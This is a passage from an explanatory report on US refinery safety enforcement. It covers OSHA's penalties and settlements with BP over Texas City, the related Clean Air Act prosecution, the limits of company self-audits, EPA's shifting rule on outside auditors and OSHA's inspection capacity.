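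OSHA could therefore solve part of the notice problem by writing a few firm minimums into the rule through the normal public process. Solving it by memorandum would be harder. A few months after the 2016 settlement, a federal appeals court held that OSHA had to use formal rulemaking to narrow a PSM exemption for retailers, according to Haynes Boone's *DC Circuit Court Finds OSHA’s Change to Process Safety Management*.

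### How much survives a contest

There appears to be no published count of how many refinery program citations OSHA withdrew, reclassified or reduced, but the cuts in individual cases can be very large. At Toledo, the judge's decision and a $45,000 settlement of other citations reduced the total from about $3 million to $80,000, a cut of 97 percent, according to Safety News Alert's *Judge reduces BP penalties for OSHA violations from 3M to 80K*. The commission's 2018 ruling lowered the total to $52,000. The reduction in this one case probably equaled about a third of all the penalties that federal OSHA had proposed under the refinery program. Settlements can also be generous to companies, as Washington State's was with Tesoro after the first Anacortes inspection.

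OSHA sometimes wins contested cases. In *Wynnewood Refining* (2019), which followed a fatal explosion, OSHRC affirmed PSM violations involving a refinery boiler after rejecting the company's argument that the standard did not cover the boiler. The judge had upheld 12 violations as serious, with penalties of $58,000, according to Business Insurance's *Citations for deadly oil refinery explosion affirmed*.

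OSHA's success rate can't be calculated from these cases, because litigated citations are not typical. An employer facing a $6,300 penalty will usually find it cheaper to pay than to fight as Delek did, with 13 days of hearings, a transcript of more than 3,100 pages and eight years of litigation. Companies are more likely to fight when the penalty is large, the alleged violation is willful or the legal question affects all their sites. OSHA may settle the cases it expects to lose. Most citations that led to a quick repair never produced a written decision, and a company may make the repair even if it wins. BP planned to modify the five valves in Attwood's dissent during scheduled shutdowns in 2012 and 2013, years before the commission dismissed the citations.

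## One company's enforcement file: BP Texas City after 2005

The penalties in OSHA's case against BP's Toledo refinery fell from about $3 million to $52,000, but between 2005 and 2012 BP agreed to pay about $85 million in OSHA penalties for Texas City. OSHA also returned to Texas City to check what the company had fixed, so the file is an unusually good test of whether penalties change a company's behavior.

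### The 2005 settlement

OSHA announced its citations for the explosion on September 22, 2005, a day before the six-month limit ran out. BP settled immediately for $21,361,500, "nearly double the next largest fine in OSHA history", according to an official statement quoted in Oil & Gas Journal's *BP to pay $21 million in Texas City refinery settlement* (2005).

The fine was so large because OSHA counted each instance of a violation separately, alleging 303 willful violations. More than half of the fine was for 167 violations involving electrical equipment that was not "intrinsically safe", meaning that it could ignite a flammable cloud, according to EHS Today's *BP to Pay $21.4 Million OSHA Fine for Fatal Texas Explosion* (2005).

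BP could correct most of these violations quickly. OSHA's *Settlement Agreement* with the company deals with 301 items in the longest citation, and BP had resolved 288 of them by the day of signing. Shutting down the unit that exploded resolved 108, permanently retiring the unit's blowdown system resolved 7, and moving the contractor trailers and their electrical equipment to a safe distance resolved 173.

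The longer-term commitments were much more open-ended. BP had to hire process safety specialists acceptable to OSHA to audit the whole refinery over two years. It then had to carry out all of their "feasible" recommendations, or explain in detail why it would not and how it would protect workers instead. A second expert would study how managers and workers communicated about safety. For three years, BP had to send OSHA its reports of process safety incidents, including near misses.

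OSHA had therefore accepted a promise to follow a plan that did not yet exist. This let specialists decide what the refinery needed, but it left room to argue later about what BP had agreed to do.

BP admitted no violation but gave up its right to contest the citations. The settlement became a final order. BP had four years to carry out the measures it had promised, and OSHA could treat a failure to carry out any one of them as a failure to abate.

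### The 2009 inspection

Four more people died at the refinery during those four years. Three died in everyday workplace accidents involving a scissor lift, a light circuit and a front-end loader. The other, a BP employee, died in a process safety accident in January 2008, when the top of a pressure vessel blew off. OSHA issued four serious PSM citations for that accident.

OSHA began a comprehensive check of BP's compliance with the settlement in May 2009, less than five months before the September 22 deadline. In late October it proposed two sets of penalties totaling $87,430,000, about four times its previous record.

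The larger part was for failure to abate. At the time, an employer that left a cited condition uncorrected after a final order faced a penalty of up to $7,000 a day. OSHA issued 270 notices and charged the maximum for 30 days on each, according to the US Department of Labor:

270 notices × $7,000 × 30 days = $56,700,000

The department's lawyers soon found that 29 of the notices were duplicates. Without them, 241 notices remained, with penalties of $50,610,000.

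The other $30,730,000 was for 439 new willful violations, at the maximum of $70,000 each. Of these, 411 involved relief devices and 28 involved procedures that lacked operating limits. The opening items in OSHA's *Citation and Notification of Penalty* (2009) each concern one relief valve whose inlet pipe lost too much pressure, the same issue as at Toledo.

Counting each instance separately again greatly increased the penalty. All 270 notices concerned just two provisions of the 2005 settlement, according to OSHA's *Fact Sheet on BP 2009 Monitoring Inspection*. OSHA alleged that BP had failed to complete 28 studies of relief devices and, in 242 instances, had not implemented an engineering standard for safety instrumented systems, which are automatic emergency controls that detect abnormal conditions and return a process to a safe state. With one notice for each provision, the penalty for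 the same 30 days would have been $420,000. OSHA's area director chose the highest penalty because BP knew the hazards and the rules well, and because of the refinery's history.

### BP's defense

BP contested everything. Claims Journal reported that the refinery's manager, Keith Casey, called its safety work "among the most strenuous and comprehensive that the refining industry has ever seen". In a later account of the dispute, BP (2012) said it had spent more than $1 billion on safety and infrastructure at the refinery between 2005 and 2009. It said it had also completed about 660 required actions and recommendations by the deadline, and that only five were in dispute. According to BP, it had petitioned OSHA the day before the deadline to clarify those five and change their dates, but OSHA rejected the petition.

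BP's and OSHA's counts can both be right, since one unfinished action can affect dozens of pieces of equipment. OSHA also acknowledged that BP had made many safety improvements. But the percentage of tasks completed is a poor measure of the danger that remained, because the unfinished work concerned relief valves and automatic emergency controls, which protect against accidents like the one in 2005.

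BP's argument that the obligations were unclear is also weaker because BP raised it late. The independent auditor had recommended the standard for safety instrumented systems in June 2006, more than three years before BP filed its petition. The settlement required BP to respond to each of the auditor's reports within 30 days and to confer with OSHA about any disagreement. But OSHA was entitled to see the same reports and could enter the refinery to check progress, so it could also have raised the problem earlier.

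### The 2010 agreement

In August 2010, BP agreed to pay the full $50.61 million for the failure-to-abate notices. It also set aside $500 million for the remaining work and promised more if necessary. OSHA's *Stipulation and Agreement* (2010) was much more specific than the 2005 settlement.

BP had to carry out a "layer of protection analysis" in every operating unit to estimate whether there were enough independent safeguards to keep a fault from causing an accident. The agreement measured any shortfall in credits, each representing a tenfold cut in the accident's probability or a comparable cut in its consequences. If an analysis found that a vessel needed three more credits, equivalent to a thousandfold reduction in risk, BP had to start work on temporary protections within 72 hours and reduce the shortfall to two credits within 90 days. If it could not, it had to shut the process down,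 unless it proposed an alternative and OSHA did not object. The PSM standard, by contrast, requires only that a company act in a "timely manner".

The agreement also changed who checked the work. BP nominated and paid independent verifiers, but OSHA could reject them. The verifiers sent their quarterly reports to OSHA, BP and the union at the same time, whereas in 2005 the experts had reported to BP, which then had ten days to pass the reports on. The verifiers checked a random 10 percent of most of the work and every analysis that had found a shortfall of three or more credits. Meeting the deadlines also carried "significant weight" in the refinery manager's pay and bonus.

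OSHA made concessions as well. BP did not have to submit its schedule for correcting deficient relief systems until February 2012, a month before the agreement ended. Much of the new equipment had to wait for planned shutdowns, so many installation dates fell after the agreement's end, according to OSHA's *BP Settlement Agreement Fact Sheet*. If BP missed the dates in those final schedules, OSHA could cite it for an ordinary PSM violation but not for failure to abate, so for much of the permanent equipment OSHA had given up the daily penalty that made the 2009 case so expensive.

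In July 2012, more than seven years after the explosion, OSHA concluded from its own verification inspections that BP had corrected all the failure-to-abate violations as the agreement required. But OSHA counted some finished studies and approved schedules as corrections before the equipment had been installed.

The larger penalty may have helped, but its effect is hard to isolate because so much else changed at the same time. BP now had exact dates, outside verifiers and a manager whose bonus was at stake. It also signed the agreement less than four months after the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded, when it had strong reasons to avoid another public fight over safety.

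### The 2012 settlement

The willful citations took almost two years longer to settle. In July 2012, BP agreed to pay $13,027,000 to resolve 409 of the 439, or about 45 percent of what OSHA had proposed for them. The US Department of Labor's *BP agrees to pay more than $13 million and abate violations* gives the outcome:

| Outcome | Original willful citations |
|---|---|
| BP accepted them as willful | 57 |
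| BP accepted them as serious | 31 |
| Grouped into 34 repeat citations | 61 |
| Grouped into 92 unclassified citations | 150 |
| OSHA withdrew them | 110 |
| Still contested | 30 |

OSHA withdrew one in four citations because BP later produced documents showing that some of the equipment met good engineering practice, was out of service or was not covered by the PSM standard. OSHA and the independent experts checked the documents. One in four is a high error rate for violations that OSHA had called willful, and it suggests the agency did not have a complete picture of the equipment even after a six-month inspection.

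The 30 unresolved citations concerned relief valves whose inlet pipes lost between 3 and 5 percent of the set pressure. OSHA and BP were waiting for a decision in the Toledo case, which OSHA later lost on this point.

The settlement required BP to finish correcting the other violations by the end of 2012. OSHA had set a deadline of November 30, 2009 for the opening items of the 2009 citation, so contesting the citations gained BP up to three years.

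### Why prosecutors used the Clean Air Act

OSHA's penalties were civil. The Occupational Safety and Health Act also has a criminal provision for employers, but under it a willful violation that causes an employee's death is only a misdemeanor, with a maximum of six months in prison for a first offense.

The Clean Air Act, in contrast, makes it a felony to knowingly violate its requirements for preventing chemical accidents. Those requirements include EPA's RMP rule, which overlaps heavily with the PSM standard, so prosecutors could charge much the same failures as felonies under the Act.

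In October 2007, BP agreed to plead guilty to one felony count, pay a $50 million fine and serve three years of probation. The criminal fine was the largest ever under the Clean Air Act, and the prosecution was the first under the Act's section on accidental releases, according to the Department of Justice's *British Petroleum to Pay More Than $370 Million* (2007). BP had used the 2005 settlement to deny all of OSHA's allegations, but it now admitted that, from 1999 until the morning of the explosion, it had failed to establish or ignored several required procedures for mechanical integrity and safe startup.

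### The victims' challenge

Prosecutors negotiated the plea without telling the victims. They had obtained a sealed court order allowing this, on the grounds that there were too many victims to consult and that publicity could harm the negotiations. When the plea became public, victims asked the court to reject it. They argued that the fine was too low, the probation terms were too lenient and the secrecy had violated the Crime Victims' Rights Act. One of their lawyers wrote on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, that the plea also did too little to protect the refinery's workers in the future.

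Twelve victims took the case to the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court. In *In re Dean* (2008), the court agreed that the government had violated the victims' rights. Prosecutors could easily have reached all of the victims, who numbered fewer than 200. But the court declined to block the plea, because the victims later had a chance to speak at a hearing, and it left the decision on the plea to the trial judge, Lee Rosenthal.

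The size of the fine mattered because the legal formula takes into account what a company may have saved by deferring repairs, according to the Southeast Texas Record's *Judge must decide to accept, reject BP plea agreement*. A fine smaller than those savings would leave the company better off for having broken the law. Rosenthal nonetheless accepted the plea on March 12 in *U.S. v. BP Products North America Inc* (2009). The daughter of a couple killed in the explosion called the decision "not right", according to the Southeast Texas Record's *Federal judge approves BP plea agreement for Texas City blast*.

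### Probation and the 2009 findings

The plea agreement tied BP's probation to the 2005 OSHA settlement, so breaching the settlement could also violate probation. Before Judge Rosenthal ruled, prosecutors said BP was meeting the required safety standards. A refinery expert hired by the victims' lawyers disagreed, saying BP had blocked independent audits and failed to maintain mechanical integrity, according to the Southeast Texas Record's *Prosecutors say BP is living up to safety standards*.

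Less than eight months after the judge accepted the plea, OSHA alleged 270 failures to comply with that settlement. The allegations gave some support to the expert's warning, at least about the condition of the equipment. They also gave prosecutors a possible reason to ask the court to punish BP for violating probation.

There seems to be no record of a court finding that BP did so. To win one, prosecutors would have had to show that the 2005 settlement required the disputed work by September 2009, which BP denied. The 2010 agreement settled the notices without BP admitting that it had broken the 2005 settlement. It also extended that settlement to March 12, 2012, exactly three years after Rosenthal's order. The date may reflect the length of BP's probation, although the agreement does not mention probation.

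### Penalties, repair costs and profits

BP also agreed in September 2010 to a separate civil penalty of $15 million for Clean Air Act violations at the refinery, a record for a single site, as Occupational Health & Safety's *BP Products Paying $15 Million Penalty for Texas Refinery* (2010) reported. The federal penalties for safety and environmental violations at Texas City came to about $150 million:

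| Case | Penalty BP agreed to pay |
|---|---|
| OSHA citations, 2005 | $21.4 million |
| Criminal fine, Clean Air Act | $50.0 million |
| Failure-to-abate notices, settled 2010 | $50.6 million |
| Civil penalty, Clean Air Act, 2010 | $15.0 million |
| Willful citations, settled 2012 | $13.0 million |

These sums were small for BP. The company said its U.S. capital spending was more than $52 billion between 2007 and 2011, or about $28 million a day, so all of the OSHA penalties together equaled about three days of that spending. BP's worldwide profit in 2009 was about $16.6 billion.

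The $50.6 million failure-to-abate penalty was about a tenth of the $500 million that BP set aside for repairs in 2010. Because BP still had to do the work after paying the penalty, it is fairer to compare the penalty with what the company gained by waiting. If BP could earn 5 percent a year on its money, postponing $500 million of spending for one year would be worth about $25 million. The penalty would therefore cancel out the gain from about two years of delay if BP had been certain that OSHA would catch it. With a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, the expected penalty would have been about $5 million, less than the gain from one year of delay.

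Daily penalties can in principle grow large enough to change this calculation. At $7,000 a day for each of the 241 valid notices, BP's liability would have grown by almost $1.7 million a day and reached $500 million in about ten months. With only two notices, one for each provision, reaching that amount would have taken about 98 years. The deterrent therefore depended mostly on how OSHA counted violations and how many days it charged for.

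### How far the file applies to other refineries

Texas City received far more attention than other refineries, with 17 OSHA inspections in about four years. BP agreed to pay OSHA about nine times as much for Texas City alone as the agency proposed in penalties for all 61 refineries in the federal inspection program, based on the CSB's total.

The case was also legally unusual because BP gave up its right to contest the 2005 citations, so OSHA had a final order almost immediately. At Toledo, by contrast, OSHA could not charge daily penalties on the main citations during eight years of litigation. Even with a final order, OSHA can issue failure-to-abate notices only if it learns that the employer missed the deadline, which usually requires sending inspectors back.

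The Texas City file shows that BP completed most of the work its agreements specified, particularly when there were firm deadlines and outsiders checked. BP appears to have done less well with hazards that nobody had yet pointed out to it. In 2009, when the refinery had been under a safety settlement for four years, inspectors found hundreds of apparent new violations there, and many of the citations stood after OSHA withdrew the mistaken ones. The Toledo refinery had a similar history.

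Texas City was probably in worse condition than most refineries, so other companies might need less pressure to make repairs. But they also faced much smaller penalties. BP faced tens of millions of dollars in fines, a felony conviction and years of outside supervision, so its response is weak evidence of how a company would respond to an ordinary penalty.

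## Audits: what company and outside auditors catch

Many refineries go years without a visit from OSHA. Between visits, the main check on a process safety program is the company's own audit. The PSM standard requires one at least every three years, and EPA's RMP rule has nearly the same requirement. EPA has also twice adopted rules requiring some companies to use outside auditors. It repealed the first version before most of it took effect, and it may repeal the second.

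### The three-year self-audit

Paragraph (o) of OSHA's process safety management (PSM) standard requires employers to certify that they have evaluated their compliance, to verify that their procedures and practices "are adequate and are being followed" (quoted in *Compliance Audits*, 2004, part of a Department of Energy handbook). At least one person who knows the process must conduct the audit. The employer must then write a report, promptly decide how to respond to each finding, and document that it has corrected the deficiencies. It must keep the two most recent reports, so an inspector can compare them.

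Checking that a company follows its procedures is much easier than checking that the procedures are adequate. An auditor can pull the test records for five relief valves and see within an hour whether staff tested them on schedule. To judge whether the tests are frequent enough or the valves large enough, the auditor may have to redo an engineer's calculations.

The standard does not require auditors to be independent of the people who run the unit. OSHA's *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)* recommends an audit leader who knows auditing techniques and is impartial toward the area under review, but an employer can ignore this advice. The standard also sets no minimum number of records to check. If auditors overlook an undersized valve, the company may be violating the equipment rules, but it has not clearly violated the audit rule.

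### Findings that came back

OSHA's refinery inspection program produced 41 citations under paragraph (o), or 4.0 percent of the PSM total. According to Marshall, most were for failing to correct problems that the company's auditors had found, or to document the corrections. At one refinery, the last two audits had both reported problems with how the company tracked and approved management of change reviews and safety checks before startup. Other companies had not resolved audit findings about outdated operating procedures, missing information on safety systems, and equipment tests done less often than the engineering codes called for.

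The pattern was different in OSHA's trial program at chemical plants and similar sites. Audits accounted for 4.5 percent of PSM citations there, and about two-thirds of those were for not carrying out or certifying the audit. Refineries mostly seem to have done their audits but neglected the follow-up, while some of the other sites skipped the audit. The two programs used different questions, which may explain part of the difference.

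The 41 citations do not show how good the audits were, but comparing what the audits should have caught with what OSHA found gives a rough test. A refinery covered by the standard since 1992 should have completed at least four audits by the time the inspections began in June 2007. Inspectors still issued an average of about 16 PSM citations per refinery after looking at only a few units. Some of those violations will have been recent, but for the rest, either several audits had missed the problem or the company had known about it and not fixed it.

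OSHA did not publish figures that would distinguish between these explanations, although its inspectors could ask for the last two audit reports at every site. The distinction matters because better auditors would help a company that misses its problems but would do little for one that ignores what its auditors find.

### What the Baker Panel found at BP

The most thorough public review of a refining company's audits came after the Texas City explosion. In August 2005 the CSB urged BP to have an independent panel examine safety at its five U.S. refineries. BP appointed an 11-member panel led by James Baker, a former secretary of state, that included a retired admiral, a United Steelworkers official and several process safety specialists. BP paid for the work, but the CSB's chairman called the result "thorough, independent, and credible" (Merritt, in *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt, Chairman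 and CEO, U.S. Chemical Safety Board*).

The panel visited the refineries, held public meetings nearby, interviewed staff and managers, and read company documents. It also surveyed employees and contractors at all five sites about process safety. Consultants reviewed the refineries' technical operations, and their findings were the main basis of the final report, according to ISHN's *Report details safety shortcomings at BP refineries* (2007). The panel could therefore check BP's audit reports against what was happening on site in several ways.

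Baker, Bowman and colleagues (2007), in *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel*, concluded that BP did not have an effective system for auditing process safety. They had four main concerns:

- **Independence:** BP relied heavily on its own employees as auditors.
- **Qualifications:** The panel doubted that all the auditors had the right expertise.
- **Scope:** Auditors mainly checked that the management systems required by law existed. They did not establish whether those systems were making the refineries safer, or how the sites compared with the best in the industry.
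- **Follow-up:** BP fixed many problems promptly but failed to track others to completion. The same findings appeared in successive audits, which suggested to the panel that BP was not correcting the underlying causes. Overdue equipment inspections and tests were a particular problem.

The concern about scope is probably the most important for other companies. An auditor who asks whether a refinery has a management-of-change procedure will get a "yes" from almost every site. Texas City had one, but operators rewrote startup steps without using it.

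The workforce survey covered whether people trusted the system enough to raise problems, which BP's compliance audits had largely left out. Managers generally gave more favorable answers than operators and maintenance workers. The panel found a very open and trusting environment at the Cherry Point refinery in Washington State, but not at Texas City, Toledo or Whiting, Indiana. All four BP refineries were subject to the same corporate standards, so a review of those standards alone would not have distinguished them. However, a survey measures opinions, and workers can be wrong about the condition of equipment they cannot see inside.

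BP's senior managers also mistook falling injury rates for a sign that process safety was acceptable, according to the panel's statement, quoted by CBS News. The panel recommended that an independent monitor report to BP's board for five years, and BP appointed one of the panel's own members, Duane Wilson.

The panel studied only BP, but its members said they were "under no illusion" that such problems were limited to BP. The settlement's audits and the board's monitor had not uncovered or corrected everything at Texas City by 2009, when an OSHA inspection still found hundreds of apparent violations there.

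### Candor and OSHA's policy on voluntary audits

An honest audit report creates the same legal risk as a list of unresolved hazard recommendations. Companies argued for years that inspectors who demanded these reports were punishing the employers who looked hardest for problems. An employer worried about this risk can audit less often, ask auditors to report orally, or have lawyers commission the audit so that it is privileged.

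OSHA responded in July 2000 with a policy on voluntary self-audits. Inspectors would not routinely ask for audit reports at the start of an inspection or use them to decide where to look. If a company had found a violation through its audit, corrected it before the inspection and taken steps to keep it from recurring, OSHA would normally not cite it. If the company was still correcting the violation in good faith, OSHA would treat the report as evidence of good faith, not willfulness, and might reduce the penalty.

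Under the policy, inspectors can still ask for the relevant part of a report if they have independent grounds to believe a particular hazard exists. The policy guides only OSHA's own staff, so it does not stop injured workers' lawyers from seeking the same documents in court.

The policy also covers only audits that no law requires, so it excludes the three-year PSM audit. This limit was part of the reason BP could not keep its consultants' relief valve calculations out of the Toledo case. Much of a refinery's serious safety work could fall outside the policy for the same reason.

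This arrangement gives companies a reason to keep the required audit narrow and do more thorough reviews separately. But if OSHA extended the protection to required audits, inspectors would lose one of the few documents that can show whether a company acts on what it knows. Protecting companies only when they fix the problem is a reasonable compromise, because it most benefits those that find and repair defects. There appears to be no published study of whether the policy led companies to audit more often or write more candid reports.

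### EPA's changing rule on outside auditors

An outside auditor has less reason to protect the refinery's managers. EPA discussed requiring outside audits as early as 1995, but the RMP rule it issued in 1996 relied on self-audits like OSHA's. It first adopted an outside audit duty in January 2017, after a presidential order on chemical safety, and has changed its position repeatedly since then:

| EPA action | When a company would need an outside audit | What happened |
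|---|---|---|
| 2017 rule | After one reportable accident, or when a regulator orders an audit | Most of the rule never took effect |
| 2019 rule | Never | Repealed the 2017 duty |
| 2024 rule | After one reportable accident, when a regulator finds conditions that could lead to a release, or when an earlier outside auditor was not competent or independent | Compliance due May 10, 2027 |
| 2026 proposal, full repeal | Never | Pending |
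| 2026 proposal, limited duty | After two reportable accidents within five years | Pending; duty would expire after ten years |

An accident is "reportable" if it causes deaths, injuries or significant property damage on site, or known harm, evacuations or sheltering off site. The duty applies to the top two tiers of the RMP rule, which include the processes covered by the PSM standard.

EPA's main reason for the repeal, given in *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2019), was that most sites were performing well. The agency preferred to seek better compliance from the poor performers instead of adding requirements for everyone. That reasoning applied to a whole group of amendments and does not fit the audit duty well, because the duty applied mainly after an accident and most of the well-performing sites would never have needed an outside auditor.

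In 2024, EPA reasoned that a single reportable accident was serious enough for an objective outsider to examine the site, and that neighbors should not have to live through a second one first. EPA still agrees with this argument, which it quotes in its latest proposal, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), but it now adds that it cannot predict which sites will have another accident. Of 801 facilities with a reportable accident between 2004 and 2013, 522 did not have another within ten years.

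Those figures also mean that 279 facilities, or 35 percent, had another accident. EPA regulates close to 12,000 facilities, and 757 of them, about 6 percent, reported an accident between 2014 and 2023. A site with one accident is therefore more than five times as likely as an average site to have one in the next decade. Much of the difference may come from size and complexity, since a large refinery has more equipment that can fail than a small water treatment plant. Still, a past accident is a crude but useful way to choose sites for closer attention.

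EPA also objects that it has no data showing that outside auditors would improve compliance across the program. The examples it cited in 2022 came from voluntary industry schemes or from other agencies' quite different programs. The agency acknowledges that some companies conduct inadequate self-audits, and that outside audits have had clear benefits when it has required them in settlements with violators. It plans to keep using them in settlements even if it repeals the general requirement for them.

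Commenters had also warned of a shortage of qualified auditors, and in 2016 an advisory panel on small businesses told OSHA to study the need for outside audits further. EPA adds that a poor audit could do harm if engineers put off important repairs to answer trivial findings. These concerns about quality are fair, but cost is a weaker objection. Full repeal of the audit duty would save companies about $7.5 million a year, roughly 3 percent of the annual savings EPA expects from the whole proposal.

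EPA also wants to realign its rule with the PSM standard, which does not require outside audits. Adam Finkel, a former OSHA director of health standards, objected that this kind of alignment always adopts the weaker rule, according to The New Lede's *As chemical accidents surge, watchdog warns of looming safety rollbacks*.

The comment period closed on April 10, 2026, and EPA does not appear to have issued a final rule by early October. OMB's federal regulatory agenda lists the rule at the proposal stage. The 2024 rule therefore remains in force, as The Texas Lawbook's *From West, Texas, To Washington, DC* (2026) notes. Companies will have to comply with its audit duty from May 2027 unless EPA acts first. If EPA chooses the limited duty, companies would have three years after the final rule to comply, and the duty would end ten years after that.

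### Who counts as independent

Under the 2024 rule, the outside auditor must know the RMP requirements, have experience with the type of site and process, and be trained in auditing. The auditor must also act impartially and gain nothing from the outcome beyond the audit fee. The auditor must have everyone at the outside firm who works on the audit sign a conflict of interest statement, and none of them may take a job with the audited company for two years after delivering the report.

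The rule lets the company's own employees, including staff from a sister refinery, join the audit team as long as its leader is independent. This could help considerably, because an operator who has run an old unit for twenty years can explain in an afternoon how it works, while an outsider may need weeks to learn it alone. But the operator may also steer the outsider toward the parts of the unit that are in good order.

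Three other provisions deal with follow-up, the main weakness OSHA cited at refineries. The company has 90 days after the audit report to decide how to respond to each finding. A senior officer must certify the response, with a warning that false statements can lead to fines and imprisonment. The company must also send its response and repair schedule to its board's audit committee or an equivalent body.

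The 2026 proposal would keep the 90-day deadline and the certification under the limited duty, but it would drop the report to the board and the two-year ban on auditors taking jobs with the company. EPA argues that boards may not be the right people to decide such questions and that it has no data showing that reports to them improve compliance. But a board controls the budget for expensive repairs, and the Baker Panel wanted BP's directors to have an independent source of information for five years. EPA also fears that the job ban deters scarce experts, since a large company may own many sites where they could otherwise work, and it has no data showing that the ban prevents accidents.

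Under both the 2024 rule and the proposal, the company still chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who is never a refinery employee can still hope to win the next audit contract. Washington State's 2009 settlement with Tesoro shows how weak this arrangement can be, since the company hired the firm that had done its previous compliance audit.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution control in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in Gujarat. The state already required certain industrial plants to submit a yearly emissions audit by an outside firm, which each plant chose and paid.

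The researchers worked with the state pollution regulator and randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. About half kept the existing system. For the rest, the researchers changed how auditors got their work and their pay:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid a fixed fee from a central fund, so the plant could not reward or punish its auditor.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat about a fifth of the auditors' measurements, choosing them at random.
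- In the second year, they tied part of the auditors' pay to accuracy.

Under the existing system, auditors reported a suspiciously large number of readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, while independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report an illegal reading as legal. Some firms audited plants under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference came from the incentives rather than from choosing more honest firms.

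Plants in the new system also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The heaviest polluters made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme cases. This effect was much smaller than the effect on honesty, but it shows that accurate reports can improve companies' behavior if a regulator is ready to use them.

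### From smokestacks to refineries

The experiment compared two ways of hiring outside auditors and included no plants that audited themselves, so it does not answer EPA's question about whether outside auditors do better than a company's own staff. Because it tested all the changes together, the results also don't show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements or the central fund.

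Process safety is also harder to check than chimney emissions. A second engineer can measure the same chimney a few weeks later and compare the two readings. To check an auditor's conclusion that a refinery's hazard analysis was adequate, a second auditor would have to study the same unit for days and might reasonably disagree. Paying auditors for accuracy makes little sense when there is no correct answer to score them against. Random assignment could also send a specialist in ammonia refrigeration to audit a refinery's acid unit, unless the regulator first grouped auditors by expertise.

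The Gujarat auditors mostly failed by reporting false numbers. At U.S. refineries, the recorded problems are more often that auditors ask narrow questions or lack expertise, or that managers leave findings unresolved. Randomly assigning auditors would not have helped Tesoro's specialists detect hydrogen damage that they were supposed to rule out under the industry's own guidance. Falsification also happens, as with the instrument checks at Texas City, but there is no estimate of how common it is.

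Some of the design could still carry over. Much of a process safety audit covers facts that a second person can check, such as the thickness of a pipe, the pressure at which a relief valve opens, the date of an operator's last training or whether a repair marked "complete" was actually made. A regulator could repeat a random sample of these checks, much as the verifiers did under OSHA's 2010 agreement with BP. Auditors of complex plants could also be assigned and paid centrally, if there are enough of them.

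EPA's limited duty would produce less useful evidence than it could. The agency wants to use the ten years to learn whether outside audits work, mainly by comparing accidents and violations before and after each audit. Between 57 and 70 facilities had more than one accident in recent five-year periods, so a decade would yield little more than a hundred audited sites. A site that has just had two accidents in five years will, on average, have fewer in the next five even without an audit, because its bad record was partly bad luck. A before-and-after comparison would therefore overstate the effect of the audits.

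EPA could avoid this by choosing at random which facilities with one past accident must use an outside auditor. Major accidents would still be too rare to compare, but EPA could inspect both groups afterward and count the violations the auditors missed and the findings the companies had not fixed.

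## Staffing records: whether regulators can inspect a refinery

Even with outside audits, government inspectors are still needed to check that the company made the repairs and to notice when an auditor's conclusion is wrong. In its 2007 report on the Texas City explosion, the CSB concluded that OSHA had too few people who could do this work and had rarely sent them to refineries.

### OSHA's record before the explosion

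Ten workers died at the Texas City refinery in the twenty years before the 2005 explosion. In that time OSHA carried out one planned PSM inspection there, in 1998. Its other visits followed accidents, complaints or referrals and were usually shorter and narrower, according to CBS News' *Probe Of 2005 BP Blast Cites Lax Oversight*. OSHA proposed $270,255 in fines over the two decades and collected $77,860 after negotiations, or less than $4,000 a year. After the explosion, BP agreed to pay a fine about 274 times the total OSHA had collected.

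Planned inspections were rare at other sites too. When OSHA issued the PSM standard, it expected select, experienced teams to spend weeks or months at a site on a "program quality verification" inspection. Between 1995 and 2005, federal inspectors completed nine such inspections in the industries OSHA had targeted, none of them at a refinery. The 26 states with their own agencies completed 48, including six at refineries. Michaels, a public health professor who later ran OSHA, highlighted these findings in a 2007 commentary.

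The CSB's lead investigator said that 0.2 percent of about 2,816 targeted facilities, or one in 500, were inspected each year. That figure evidently includes state inspections, since 57 inspections in ten years is 5.7 a year, or 0.2 percent of 2,816. Federal OSHA alone averaged about one inspection a year, although it was responsible for Texas, Louisiana and New Jersey, where much of the industry is concentrated.

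The CSB put much of the blame on OSHA's practice of choosing sites by their injury rates, which do not show which refineries might explode. Richard Fairfax, OSHA's enforcement director, replied that the agency had worked hard to direct its resources "to where we think we need to be". Choosing sites by injury rate was defensible for an agency that covers most American workplaces. Traumatic injuries killed 5,070 U.S. workers in 2024, according to Common Dreams' *'Death on the Job' Report Details Workplace Safety Decline Under Trump* (2026), while OSHA counted 52 deaths from major refinery releases in fifteen years.

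The CSB's finding that OSHA had too few qualified inspectors is less certain than the inspection counts. OSHA did not give the board the information it had asked for, so the board inferred the shortage from other evidence.

### Whether OSHA met recommendation R8

OSHA's head, Edwin Foulke, responded to the report by promising more than 100 refinery inspections that year, according to EHS Today's *BP, OSHA Respond to Texas City Report* (2007). A year into its refinery program, OSHA had published results from 14 refineries. It finished the inspections in 2011, according to Marshall.

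The CSB had asked for more than a single round of visits. Its recommendation R8 called for a permanent increase in OSHA's ability to inspect dangerous sites, and it had four parts. The Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2019) describes what OSHA did about each:

| What R8 asked for | What OSHA reported | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the riskiest sites, using safety indicators and EPA data | It draws sites from EPA's list, explosives industry codes, past PSM citations and local knowledge | Partly |
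| Inspect those sites comprehensively | It uses a shorter "gap analysis" based on a changing list of questions | No |
| Hire or develop enough highly trained, experienced inspectors | It trained 411 federal and 293 state staff and set minimum experience for inspection teams | Unclear |
| Expand PSM training | It added two advanced courses to the existing two and ran them more than 20 times | Yes |

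In September 2019, twelve and a half years after issuing R8, the board closed it as an "acceptable alternative action".

EPA's list shows which sites hold dangerous chemicals, but OSHA included sites from every level of EPA's program, so being on the list is weak evidence of how risky a site is. Past citations and local knowledge are better evidence of how well a company runs its plant, but OSHA has little of either for sites it has seldom visited.

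The gap analysis departs further from what the CSB wanted. It is the method used in the chemical plant program, which Marshall himself described in 2012 as "not comprehensive".

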